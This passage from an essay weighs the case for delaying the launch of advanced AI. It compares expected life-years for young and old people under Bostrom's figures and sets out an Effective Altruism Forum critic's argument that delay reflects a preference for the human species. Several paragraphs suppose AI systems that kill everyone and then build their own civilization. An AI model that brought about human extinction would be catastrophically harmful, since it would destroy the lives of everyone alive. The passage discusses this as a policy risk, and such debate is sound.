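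### What a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old stand to gain

Without a catastrophe, a 20-year-old can expect about 57 more years and an 80-year-old 8.5. The table shows how a ten-year delay changes their expected years of life, counting every year equally. The last four rows assume that without the delay, the launch would happen now, with a 20% risk of killing everyone.

| Effect of a ten-year delay | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
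|---|---|---|
| Postpones an otherwise certain extinction | +9.9 | +6.9 |
| Risk stays at 20%, safe AI does not lengthen lives | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Risk falls to 10%, safe AI does not lengthen lives | +6.7 | +1.5 |
| Risk stays at 20%, safe AI gives people 1,400 more years | −5 | −690 |
| Risk falls to 10%, safe AI gives people 1,400 more years | +130 | −640 |

If safe AI does not lengthen lives, both people gain from the ten-year delay. The 20-year-old has more reason to care whether the delay lowers the risk, because the 80-year-old is unlikely to live long after it ends.

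If safe AI gives people 1,400 more years, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old have opposing interests in the delay. The 20-year-old has about a 99% chance of surviving it and gains as long as it cuts the risk from 20% to below 19.6%. The 80-year-old has only a 38% chance of surviving it. Even if the delay removed the risk completely, the 80-year-old could expect about 530 more years, compared with 1,120 from an immediate launch.

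Bostrom cautions that people's stated preferences may not match these interests, because people also care about their relatives and disagree about how risky the launch is. He also notes that giving extra weight to the wishes of the old gives extra weight to their concern for their children and grandchildren, which shifts the best date slightly later again.

### Delay for the sake of people or of humanity

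A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the standard case for delaying AI is less utilitarian than it looks. The standard case holds that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small cut in the risk justifies a long delay. This makes sense for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization of their own. According to the critic, a utilitarian who gives equal weight to all beings with feelings or preferences has no automatic reason to think this civilization worth less than a human one. On this account, people who still want a delay are relying on a preference for the human species.

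The critic accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways, such as by showing that AIs would not be conscious or would create great suffering, but says that advocates rarely develop these arguments. One commenter replied that nobody knows whether AIs would have any moral worth, so the claim that an AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one also needs evidence. The critic answered that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilization could also be better than ours. Other commenters said that people can only judge the future by their own values, and that their children will share far more of those values than an AI would.

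None of this affects the case for delay based on people alive today. They would lose the same years whether or not the AIs that replaced them were conscious, and the critic agrees that extinction would be terrible for them. But the critic argues that concern for them favours faster development, because AI could cure diseases and slow ageing. On this reasoning, only someone who puts the risk of extinction above about 50%, or who is unusually averse to risk, should want a delay, and anyone who puts it below about 15% should prefer speed.

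The critic gives the example of a 2% risk of extinction that a ten-year pause would cut to 1%. About 68 million people die each year, so about 680 million, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause to avoid a 1% chance that everyone dies. The commenter accepted that a pause isn't worthwhile if future lives count for nothing and it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger reduction.

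The comparison holds only if safe AI would have saved those 680 million people and given them much longer lives. If safe AI would give everyone 1,400 more years, the average person alive today loses about 90 years because of the pause. If safe AI would not lengthen lives at all, the same people die during those ten years with or without the pause, and the pause adds about half a year to the average life. The 15% threshold also leaves out how quickly waiting makes AI safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the corresponding threshold at actual death rates is about 6%.

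The critic also doubts that most people care much about the survival of the species, and compares two futures. In the first, everyone lives for a hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and aliens take over the Earth. In the second, everyone suffers for two years and dies, but new humans replace them. The critic expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but because the choice is between a century of happiness and two years of misery, this preference would show only that humanity's survival isn't all they care about. Someone could choose the utopia and still be willing to give up a year of life to keep humanity going.

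Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could respect such wishes without first settling the value of future generations. Governments would spend up to the amount that citizens alive today are willing to pay on projects that mostly benefit people not yet born, such as refuges that could help civilization recover from a catastrophe. Longtermists could then try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay more.
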